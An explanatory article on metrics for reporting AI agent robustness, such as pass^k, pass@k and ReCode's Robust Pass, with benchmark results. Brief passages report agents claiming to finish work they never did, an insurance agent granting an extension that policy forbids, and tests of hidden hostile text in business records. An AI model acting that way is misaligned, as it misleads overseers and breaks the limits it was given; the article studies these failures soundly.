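# Metrics for reporting agent robustness alongside accuracy

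## What a success rate leaves out

Robustness metrics for AI agents measure how much of an agent's success remains when someone reruns a task, rewords the request, or gives the agent tools that fail. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools (a database lookup, a payment function, a web browser) and reading their results. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a public agent benchmark as a shared, published suite of tasks for scoring agents. The usual score is the success rate, the fraction of attempts in which the agent completed its task. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls task completion the predominant measure of agent performance but notes that it gives limited insight into failures.

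A success rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again tomorrow, or the same task if another customer worded it differently. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to run an agent unattended.

### One task, from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a set of customer-service tasks, includes one about a customer named Mei Davis. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She prefers whichever saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts.

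A second language model plays Mei. It follows an instruction that gives her identity and wishes and describes her as sad, in debt and very brief. The agent has no access to this instruction. It has the policy document and fifteen tools, some that read the shop's database of 500 users and 1,000 orders and some that change it. It has to find out everything else by asking.

When the simulated Mei ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state: a return request for the water bottle, a refund to her credit card, and no other changes. The program also searches the agent's messages for 54.04 and 41.64, the dollar savings from the return and the exchange. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the program multiplies the results, so the agent gets a 1 only if it passes both. The order in which the agent looked things up and the way it phrased its answers don't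 affect the score.

This kind of grading requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome. If the instruction left out Mei's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name different cards in different runs, and even a faultless agent would produce different final databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran draft tasks, read the conversations and tightened the instructions until they found no ambiguity. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones with low success rates. Even with a well-specified task, an agent that issues the return without asking Mei to confirm has broken the shop's policy but can still earn a 1. A score of 0 also doesn't distinguish an agent that politely gave up from one that refunded the wrong order (see "Scoring safe failures apart from harmful ones").

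A *trial* is one complete run of an agent on one task under one condition. *Clean accuracy* is the share of trials on the original, unmodified tasks that succeed. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks, so an agent that attempts each task once and succeeds on 69 has a clean accuracy of 69/115, or 60%. If the agent attempts each task several times, clean accuracy is calculated over all the trials.

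Agents sometimes score zero on a task because of errors in the benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications in the other 24. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the successor benchmark, reports that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the original retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In the new telecom tasks, where the customer model has tools that limit what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, has since added a broad set of community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, in a release that Barres dates to March 2026. An agent's clean accuracy therefore depends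 partly on which version of the tasks was used.

### Repeated runs, reworded requests, broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate variation between repeated runs with the example of a customer asking an airline's agent for a refund. Given the same question and policy in five runs, the agent approves the refund in three and refuses it in two. This happens partly because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 should make the model always pick the most likely word. In practice, hardware rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still change the output.

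Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the program around a model that passes it tool results and carries out its calls), and ran every combination ten times at each of two temperatures. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Most papers, they write, run each task only once, so a reported gain of two or three points could be due to chance.

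The choice of scaffold can affect an agent's success rate far more than chance does, though it doesn't always. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4%, a gap no wider than the spread between its identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its scaffold. For a model like Devstral-2, a score reported without naming the scaffold could be off by almost half.

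A swing of a few points over 500 tasks also understates how much results vary on any single task, since lucky and unlucky results cancel out in the total. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial web software, reports cases where a model's scores on the same task varied widely across three runs and included a zero. The models Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's was not reproducible.

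An agent can also fail when a user rewords a request. For example, it might book the right flight when asked to "Book me a flight to NYC departing Friday morning" but search the wrong date when asked for a flight to New York City "leaving on Friday AM". To produce many such rewordings, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five new versions of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.

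The tools an agent uses can change while the user's request stays the same. For example, a web search might return a "service unavailable" error halfway through a research task. One agent might wait and try again, while another reports that no results exist. Even when no tool fails, an update to a flight database might rename the field `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and give a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00.

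Agents with similar success rates can perform very differently when their tools fail. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Each tool call had a 40% chance of returning an error or a corrupted answer, up to a limit of five per task. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 points, and the one small rise was within the noise. On the 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 64.9% with working tools and GLM-4.7 scored 60.5%, close enough that a buyer might choose on price. With failing tools, they scored 56.1% and 29.8%. Chen and colleagues describe the 40% rate as an intentionally severe stress test, so these results are not forecasts of performance with ordinary tools.

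Rewordings, tool failures and interface changes are *perturbations*, deliberate changes to the instruction, tools or environment that leave the task solvable and its correct outcome unchanged. A perturbed version of a task is a *variant*. Repeating a run is not a perturbation, since nothing is changed, but the variation between repeated runs also affects every perturbed score. If an agent scores three points lower after a rewording, and each version ran once, the drop is no larger than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs. Measuring a perturbation's effect therefore also requires repeated trials of the unperturbed task.

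A score of 0 is meaningful only if the task can still be solved. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice to payee A. If the usual payment route is disabled but an approved backup still works, the task is the same but the agent needs another plan. If every approved route is disabled, even a perfect agent scores 0. If the payee on the invoice changes from A to B, the task is different, and the old answer key will grade it wrongly.

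Such slips can greatly change a result. In the same paper, Shahriyar and colleagues tested resistance to hostile text hidden in business records. A common rule accepts any edit that keeps the record's text similar enough to the original, and under that rule Mistral-7B appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. Only 26 tasks had a successful attack on a valid test. On the other 38, every success the rule counted came from an edit that had changed the task itself. Graders can also fail to credit correct responses. Chen and colleagues built some episodes with every path blocked, where the right response is to stop and escalate to a person. They used these episodes only for training because the benchmarks' graders give no credit for stopping correctly.

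### The results table

All of these trials fit into one table. It has an entry for each task $i$, condition $c$ and trial $t$, and the entry $x_{i,c,t}$ is 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it failed. Here is a small invented one, with four tasks, three conditions and two trials in each cell:

| Task | Clean | Reworded | Failing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
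| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Clean accuracy is the mean of the clean column. With $N$ tasks and $T$ trials of each,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{i,\text{clean},t}$$

which here is 5/8, or 62.5%. Every other robustness metric starts from the same entries and boils them down in another way.

The product of a task's two clean entries is 1 only if both trials succeeded. That holds for tasks 1 and 2, so the agent solves 50% of the tasks every time. The minimum of a task's entries across the reworded and failing-tools columns is 1 only for task 1, which gives 25%. (The product and minimum of ones and zeros are equal. The two metrics differ because the first covers repeats and the second covers variants.) The mean of the failing-tools column is 3/8 and the clean mean is 5/8, so the agent kept 60% of its clean success rate. An area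 metric needs more columns, with the same perturbation at several strengths, such as tools that fail 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The metric is the area under the curve of the column means.

The same 24 trials give one agent scores of 62.5%, 50%, 25% and 0.6, all of them correct. Readers can't reconstruct the table of results from any of these numbers, which is a good reason to publish it. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard comes close to this with a heatmap of tasks against agents, where each cell's colour shows the fraction of reruns that solved the task.

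### Agent A and agent B

Mean accuracy doesn't measure an agent's consistency, even when every trial is clean. Suppose two agents are tested on a benchmark of ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six and never solves the other four, so its clean accuracy is 60%. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.65, independently on every trial, so its expected clean accuracy is 65%. This example adapts a contrast that Rabanser and colleagues draw between two agents at 60%, one with a fixed set of successes and one that fails unpredictably. Here B has five extra points to make the choice between the agents harder.

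B is more accurate than A on average, but someone who ran the benchmark once would see B ahead only about half the time. A scores six out of ten every time, while B scores seven or more in about 51% of runs, exactly six in 24%, and five or fewer in 25%.

Repeated trials make A and B easy to tell apart. A's results vary between tasks but not between trials of the same task, while B has the same chance of success on every task and its results vary from trial to trial. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting this split as an intraclass correlation, which is the variance between tasks divided by the sum of the between-task and within-task variances. The correlation is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the paper's illustration, two agents both have 73% accuracy, but one has a correlation of 0.66 and the other 0.30, and the paper calls the second one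 unpredictable.

The correlation describes where the variation comes from, but it doesn't measure how far a user can rely on the result. An agent that solved every task 95% of the time would also get a 0, because its success rate is the same on every task, and nearly everyone would prefer that agent to A.

A mostly suits people who need the same job done repeatedly with nobody checking. An airline that runs A can find out which four kinds of request A gets wrong and send those to human staff, and A will handle the other six correctly every time. This wouldn't work with B, because it fails about one time in three on every kind of request. Two customers in identical circumstances can also get different answers from B, which Rabanser and colleagues count as a legal risk as well as an embarrassment.

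This argument holds only if the airline knows which four tasks A fails. To find out, it has to run every task several times, and its real requests have to resemble the tested ones. A user who has a single unfamiliar task and can't tell whether it is one of the six A can do is better off with B, which has a 65% success rate. B is also better for a programmer whose tests catch bad attempts, because B may well succeed on the next try, while A will fail its four tasks however often it tries.

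Rabanser and colleagues also address a more general objection, that a good enough agent would make the question moot because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. They accept this at 100% accuracy, but reply that current agents fall short of that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. At 60% or 65% accuracy, two agents can still differ widely in consistency. The airline cares about B's chance of getting the same request right every time it comes in, which falls with each repetition.

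## τ-bench: success on every repeated trial

In the τ-bench paper, first released in 2024, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that k independent trials of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. They contrasted it with pass@k, an older code-generation metric that measures the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Both equal the ordinary success rate at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

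The pass@k metric suits programming because a programmer can run ten attempts at a function through unit tests and keep one that passes. Customer service usually has no such tests to identify a successful attempt. Yao and colleagues excluded methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer.

The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer's wording varied between trials of the same task. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore also measures how well an agent handles ordinary variation in conversation.

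GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models Yao and colleagues tested. It solved 61.2% of the retail tasks at k = 1 and just under 25% at k = 8. These figures are now out of date. Steel.dev, a third-party tracker, listed a top τ-bench score of 88.2% in April 2026. But the entries it annotates are pass^1 scores copied from the benchmark's own leaderboard, and a single-run rate of 88.2% is compatible with any pass^8 between 37% and 88%. Newer benchmarks with the same design are more useful for recent results at higher k.

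### Estimating pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. Pick $k$ of the $n$ trials at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to do this, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. The share of all-success picks is the estimate for that task, and averaging over tasks gives

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

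The pass@k formula works the same way, except that it counts the picks that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1.

The pass^k estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If the agent's true success rate on the task is $p$, any set of $k$ trials has probability $p^k$ of containing only successes, so the expected share of all-success sets is also $p^k$.

Many people use $(c/n)^k$ instead. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, gives it as the definition. This shortcut amounts to drawing the $k$ trials with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times. With 8 successes in 10 trials and $k = 8$, drawing without replacement gives 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × … × 1/3 = 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut uses 8/10 for every draw and gives 16.8%. The gap is small when there are many more trials than draws. In the explainer's example, with 70 successes in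 100 trials and $k = 3$, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased formula 33.9%.

At first sight the 10-trial example seems to favor the shortcut. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 80% has a true pass^8 of 0.8⁸, which is also 16.8%. But such an agent gets exactly 8 successes in 10 trials only 30% of the time:

| Successes in 10 trials | Probability | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | $(c/n)^8$ |
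|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| **Average over all outcomes** | | **16.8%** | **28.7%** |

The shortcut overestimates because a lucky 9 or 10 raises it much more than an unlucky 6 or 7 lowers it.

The unbiased formula is noisy when k is close to n. With 10 trials of this task, its estimate is 100% about one time in nine and 20% or less otherwise, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Running 20 trials cuts the standard deviation to 18 points. Averaging over a benchmark of 115 such tasks would reduce it more, to under 3 points even with 10 trials each. When k equals n, each task contributes either 0 or 1, and pass^k is the share of tasks the agent solved every time.

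### Why the overall average isn't enough

Agent A has a pass^k of 60% at every k because it succeeds on the same six tasks in every trial. Agent B leads with 65% at k = 1 but falls behind A at k = 2, with 42%, and drops to 18% at k = 4. On pass@4, B is ahead, with 98.5% to A's 60%.

Average success rates alone don't determine pass^k. Raising A's 60% to the fourth power gives 13%, far below its true pass^4 of 60%. For an agent with average success rate $m$, pass^k can lie anywhere from $m^k$, when every task is equally hard for the agent (as for B), up to $m$, when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest (as for A). GPT-4o was in between. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its 61.2% would have fallen to 2% at k = 8, so a result near 25% means that its successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

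*Pass@k vs Pass^k* cubes an airline agent's overall 70% success rate and concludes that it has a 34.3% chance of handling three consecutive rebooking requests. That is correct if the three requests are drawn at random from everything customers ask, but pass^3 repeats the *same* request three times. The distinction matters for choosing between A and B. On four requests drawn at random, B does better, getting all of them right 18% of the time compared with 13% for A.

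Pass^k also gives no credit for failing consistently, but outcome consistency does. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has higher outcome consistency than one with 80.8% accuracy (see "The Princeton reliability profile: one score or twelve").

### Thinkingbox: twenty trials of 507 tasks

In August 2026 Microsoft released Thinkingbox, which made much more extensive use of repeated trials than τ-bench had. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes 507 tasks from five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. In one task a guest asks for a quiet room. The agent has to obtain the booking reference, add the preference to the booking and close the open support ticket with the right resolution. As on τ-bench, the grade depends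 on the final database. For 30 tasks a language model also checks the final message, for instance whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. Each trial starts from a fresh copy of the records, so one attempt can't affect the next.

Microsoft ran twelve models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate at k = 1, 65.36%. Its pass@20 was 91.12% and its pass^20 was 25.25%. It solved 128 tasks on all 20 trials, 45 on none, and the other 334 about 61% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, a success rate of 65.36% would have given a pass^20 of about 0.02%, which is less than one task, so GPT-5.4 must solve many of the tasks nearly every time.

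The 128 tasks may not all be safe to hand over, because an agent that solves a task 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of succeeding on 20 trials in a row. An agent that solves it 90% of the time has a 12% chance.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the paper on the benchmark, have since extended the results to 18 models. These are the six with the highest success rates at k = 1:

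| Model | k = 1 | pass@20 | Solved on all 20 trials | Never solved | pass^20 (unbiased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 106 | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 45 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 82 | 67 | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 102 | 58 | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 147 | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 31 | 13.4% |

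GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the hypothetical A and B. Their success rates at k = 1 differ by less than a point. On three quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in every trial or failed in every trial. Its results were mixed on the other 129, while Kimi-K3's were mixed on 408. A company automating a fixed list of routine requests could rely on GPT-6 Astra for more than three times as many of them as on Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are also about level at k = 1, but Opus 5 is 22 points ahead on pass^20.

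Li and colleagues give GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, five points more than Microsoft's 25.25%, because they use the estimator $(c/n)^{20}$. They explain that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely separates weak models. That is a fair reason to use $(c/n)^{20}$ for comparing models near the bottom, such as Grok-4.3, which solved no task on all 20 trials and still gets 0.72%, but a poor reason to quote the result as a probability. The paper's figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is exactly 241 out of 507, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula and isn't strictly comparable with the others in its column.

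Li and colleagues also note that their results cover only synthetic reconstructions of business cases, not a representative sample of office work. The simulated customer always cooperates and never changes its mind.

### Results at smaller k

Most benchmarks repeat each task only three to five times. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) presents 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping to test whether a memory of past work improves agents. Microsoft ran GPT-5.1 without memory five times on each task. The model completed fewer than half of the tasks reliably, and only about 30% of the travel tasks succeeded on all five runs. Microsoft estimates the variation caused by the simulated customer at about 1% and attributes the rest to the agent. In a later update, Microsoft (2026) reported about a 5% improvement on STATE-Bench and τ-bench when agents could use a memory of procedures.

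*E-Bench* (2026) tested eleven models on multi-step changes to product data, with no partial credit. The leader, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.79% over three trials, with a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. GPT-5.5 was almost five points behind it on pass@3 but only about one point behind on pass^3. Requiring success on two more trials can also reverse the order of models with similar averages. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 scores 0.68 at k = 1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.67, but on pass^3 GPT-5.2 drops to 0.53 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.58.

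*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate at k = 1 and calls the result robustness. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.42. An agent that solved the same tenth of the tasks on every trial and failed the rest would also score 1, so the ratio is only informative alongside the success rate.

### Choosing k and paying for it

A pass^3 from one benchmark and a pass^20 from another are not comparable, because a larger k requires a more reliable agent for the same score. To get half the credit for a task, an agent must solve it about 79% of the time at k = 3, 92% at k = 8 and 97% at k = 20. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time gets 73% of the credit at k = 3, 43% at k = 8 and 12% at k = 20.

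The right k depends on how often the same request recurs and how much harm a failure does. A small k is enough when a person will notice the occasional failure and fix it. For an agent that issues thousands of refunds unattended, even k = 20 is a lenient test. If a benchmark's designers publish the whole curve from k = 1 up to the number of trials, as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench, they don't have to choose one k for everyone.

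Large values of k also magnify the effect of faults in the benchmark. Li and colleagues count server errors as failed trials. If errors affected 1% of trials at random, a perfect agent would score 99% at k = 1 but 82% at k = 20. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of Thinkingbox that reports these errors separately. This is the better practice for any metric that requires every trial to succeed.

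Mistakes by the simulated customer have the same effect. Barres and colleagues counted critical customer errors in 12% of conversations on τ-bench's original retail tasks. If those errors occurred at random and each one made its trial fail, a faultless agent would get a pass^8 of only 36%. Customer errors may therefore explain part of GPT-4o's fall to 25%. In Thinkingbox, an automatic audit flagged 10.4% of the customer's follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 for unsupported or contradictory claims, compared with 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers rejected about half of the flags they checked, and Li and colleagues did not validate the rates for individual models. Even so, customer errors could account for some of the 22-point gap between the two models on pass^20.

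The trials also have to be independent. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of 164 short coding tasks, and it returned five identical programs on 122 of them. They had not verified the settings of those runs and advise caution. If the identical programs came from something other than the model, such as a stored answer, success on all five trials is no more informative than success on one.

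Repeating trials was affordable even in 2024. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent cost $0.38 per task and the simulated customer $0.23, so one pass through the 115 tasks comes to about $70 and eight passes to about $560. Yao and colleagues put one pass at around $200, which is closer to the cost of three passes at these rates. Li and colleagues estimate that the 10,140 trials each model needs on Thinkingbox would cost about $870 for GPT-5.4, $3,200 for Claude Opus 5 and $36,800 for o3-pro, using public prices from September 2026 and leaving out the simulated customer.

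Much of that money is wasted if the only goal is an accurate average. The standard error of GPT-5.4's average is 1.6 points with twenty trials per task and would be about 2.1 with one. The difference is small because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. *VitaBench* (2025) ran 32 trials and resampled them to see how closely the average of fewer runs matched the average of all 32. This is a sensible way to choose the number of runs for an average, but pass^k needs at least k runs, and preferably many more.

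The cost ranking also changes when a task counts only if the model solves it on every trial. Li and colleagues first divided each model's total cost by its number of successful trials. GPT-5.6-sol was cheapest at $0.127 per successful trial, and GPT-6 Astra was eighth at $0.291. When they divided by the number of tasks solved on all 20 trials instead, GPT-5.4 was cheapest at $6.80 per task, and GPT-6 Astra was second at $7.45.

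### Users who can check and retry

Pass^k is the wrong metric for someone who can recognize a bad result and easily try again, such as the programmer with tests who was better off with agent B. B produces a working solution within two attempts 88% of the time and within three attempts 96% of the time, compared with 60% for A in both cases. On Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 would be the best of the six models for such a user, with a pass@20 of 93.9%, and GPT-6 Astra would be the worst, with 71.0%. Few people would try twenty times, so pass@2 or pass@3 is usually more realistic.

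The user has to be able to tell success from failure. Tests can show this for code, but a hotel guest can't see the booking system, and agents often report finishing work they never did (see "Scoring safe failures apart from harmful ones").

On tasks that change records, pass@k overstates what retrying would achieve in a live system, unless the operator can reverse each failed attempt. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an insurance customer who has already had two payment extensions in a year, the maximum allowed, asks for another. The agent sees both extensions in the customer's history but grants a third. In the benchmark, the next trial starts from a clean database with two extensions on record. At a real insurer, the third extension would still be on record, and a second attempt would have to undo it.

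Both metrics use the same success counts, so benchmark developers don't have to choose which kind of user to serve. If they publish $c$ and $n$ for every task, an airline can compute pass^8 and a programmer can compute pass@3.

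## ReCode: the worst result across variants of a task

Pass^k repeats a request word for word and gives credit only if every attempt succeeds. For code generation, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a score that applies the same all-or-nothing rule to several differently worded versions of each task.

Wang and colleagues tested models, not agents. Each model received a function's name and its docstring, a short description of what the function should do. It wrote the code in one go, and the researchers checked the code with unit tests. They then altered the prompts with more than 30 kinds of edit that might occur in ordinary programming, such as typos, synonyms and new variable names. CodeGen-16B solved one problem when the function was named `remove_lowercase` but failed when it was named `removeLowercase`.

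### Robust Pass, Robust Drop and Robust Relative

For each problem and each kind of edit, ReCode generates $s$ random variants. Here is an invented example with five problems and $s = 3$, in which the model answers each prompt once:

| Problem | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
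| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Robust Pass is the share of problems that the model solves in every variant. Only problems 1 and 2 qualify, so Robust Pass is 40%. The calculation excludes the original prompt.

Robust Drop is the loss as a fraction of the success rate on the originals. The model solved 60% of the originals, so the drop is (60 − 40)/60, or 33%.

Robust Relative is the share of problems where an edit changed the result in either direction. Problem 3 went from right to wrong in one variant and problem 4 went from wrong to right, so the score is 2/5, or 40%. Lower is better. Wang and colleagues concede that it's arguable whether an unexpected success should count against a model, but an agent isn't robust if it books the right flight only when the customer makes a typo.

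The model also got 9 of the 15 variants right, or 60%, the same as on the originals, so an average would have shown no loss.

If the model writes $n$ answers to every variant, the general definitions are

$$\text{Robust Pass} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{n-r_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{Robust Drop} = 1-\frac{\text{Robust Pass}}{\text{pass@}k}$$

where $N$ is the number of problems and $r_i$ is the number of rounds, out of $n$, in which the model solved all $s$ variants of problem $i$. A larger $s$ makes Robust Pass stricter and a larger $k$ makes it more lenient, because one perfect round out of $k$ is enough. With one answer per prompt, Robust Relative is the number of right-to-wrong changes plus the number of wrong-to-right changes, divided by the number of problems.

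When a model answers each variant several times, Robust Pass groups the answers by position, so the third answer to one variant is matched with the third answer to another. These answers have no real connection, so shuffling the answers to one variant can change the score. The main results avoid this problem because each model answered each variant once, always picking the most likely next word.

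### The 2022 results

The nine models in the paper are long obsolete, and their scores are now useful mainly for showing how far the metrics can diverge. CodeGen-16B-mono, the strongest, solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 problems as originally written. It solved 21 under every docstring edit, for a Robust Pass of 12.8% and a Robust Drop of 58%. Its Robust Relative was 35.4%, or 58 problems. About 29 of those were losses, and the rest were problems it failed as written but solved in at least one edited version.

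These are the average Robust Drops over all nine models, on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems:

| Part of the prompt edited | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Function name | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| Code syntax | 72.6% | 93.4% |
| Code format | 43.3% | 45.7% |

(For syntax and format, the prompt also included the first half of a correct solution, and the edits changed that half.)

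Wang and colleagues used $s = 5$ variants for each kind of edit, but each row of the table pools all the kinds in its category. To get credit for a problem under docstring edits, a model had to solve 50 variants, five for each of ten kinds. The paper describes only six kinds of function-name edit, so the larger drop for docstrings could be partly due to the greater number of variants. The finding that syntax edits hurt most is less open to this doubt, because the paper describes only six kinds of those too.

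Robust Relative can make a weak model look good. GPT-J-6B had the best score on HumanEval docstrings, 11%, but it solved only 12% of the original problems, so it had few successes to lose. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three metrics.

Newer models do far better on similar edits. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on code with misleading comments, misleading print statements and other changes that don't affect what the code does. Models lost 14.1% on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.0% and GPT-5 lost nothing on average. But these are changes in the mean, which didn't change in the invented example above either.

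### The worst case and the worst condition

The survey by Xu (2026), *AI Agent Systems*, gives general formulas for both ways of summarizing such results. If $s_{i,m}$ is 1 when the agent solves task $i$ under perturbation $m$ and 0 when it fails, then for $N$ tasks and $M$ perturbations

$$\text{RobustSucc} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_{i,m}, \qquad \text{WorstSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_m s_{i,m}$$

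The left-hand formula is the mean over all variants. The right-hand one is the *per-task worst case*, the share of tasks solved under every variant tested.

ReCode's metric is easy to confuse with the *worst condition*, the lowest average success rate among the perturbation types. OccuBench reports this kind of minimum across fault types (see "OccuBench: the share of the clean score that survives faults"). ReCode takes the minimum for each task before averaging over tasks, whereas the worst condition is the minimum after averaging, and the difference between the two results can be very large.

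Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in four conditions and succeeds on 80%, 70%, 70% and 70% of them. Its score in the worst condition is 70%. If it fails the same three tasks in each of the 70% conditions, and two of those three in the 80% condition, it solves the other seven tasks in every condition and the per-task worst case is also 70%. But the agent has 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11 failures in total, so it could fail each of the ten tasks at least once, which would make the per-task worst case 0. If failures in different conditions were unrelated, the per-task worst case would be about 27%.

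In general, with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\sum_{m}(1-p_m)\right) \;\le\; \text{WorstSucc} \;\le\; \min_m p_m$$

So the success rate under the worst condition is only an upper limit on the per-task worst case. The lower limit, 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, is useful when success rates are very high. GPT-5's failure rates under TREAT's four kinds of perturbation add up to about 2%, so it must have solved at least about 98% of the tasks under all four. For most agents the limits are too far apart to be useful, and a reader needs the results for each task.

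### More variants, lower scores

The per-task worst case falls as a benchmark's designers add variants, even if the rewording has no effect on the agent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on anything, at random, passes five variants in a row 59% of the time:

| Success rate on each variant | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
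| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues measured CodeGen-16B-mono's Robust Drop for every $s$ from 1 to 10. The drop kept growing with $s$ but started to level off, and they recommended $s = 5$ as a compromise between computation and severity. *CodeFort* (2024), which trains models to resist ReCode's edits, used $s = 10$ to make the test harder. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) used $s = 5$, and *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applied the metric to a system that translates C programs into Rust. Robust Pass scores from these papers can be compared only if the number of variants is the same.

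The number of trials matters just as much. With five variants and three trials of each, the same 90% agent scores 21% if a task counts only when all 15 trials succeed, but 87% if a variant counts as solved when at least two of its three trials succeed. With one trial per variant, it scores 59%. All three scores are "worst-case success over five variants", so a score with that label is hard to interpret without the number of trials and the rule for combining them.

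A simple control for random failure is to run the original task as many times as there are variants. If an agent has a pass^5 of 59% on the originals and solves 59% of tasks in all five rewordings, the rewordings did not lower its reliability. If it solves only 40%, the 19-point difference is a fair estimate of their effect. Code-generation studies partly avoid the need for this control by having the model always pick its most likely word. Agent studies can't rely on this, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 did not reduce the variation between their runs.

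### One bad variant fails every model

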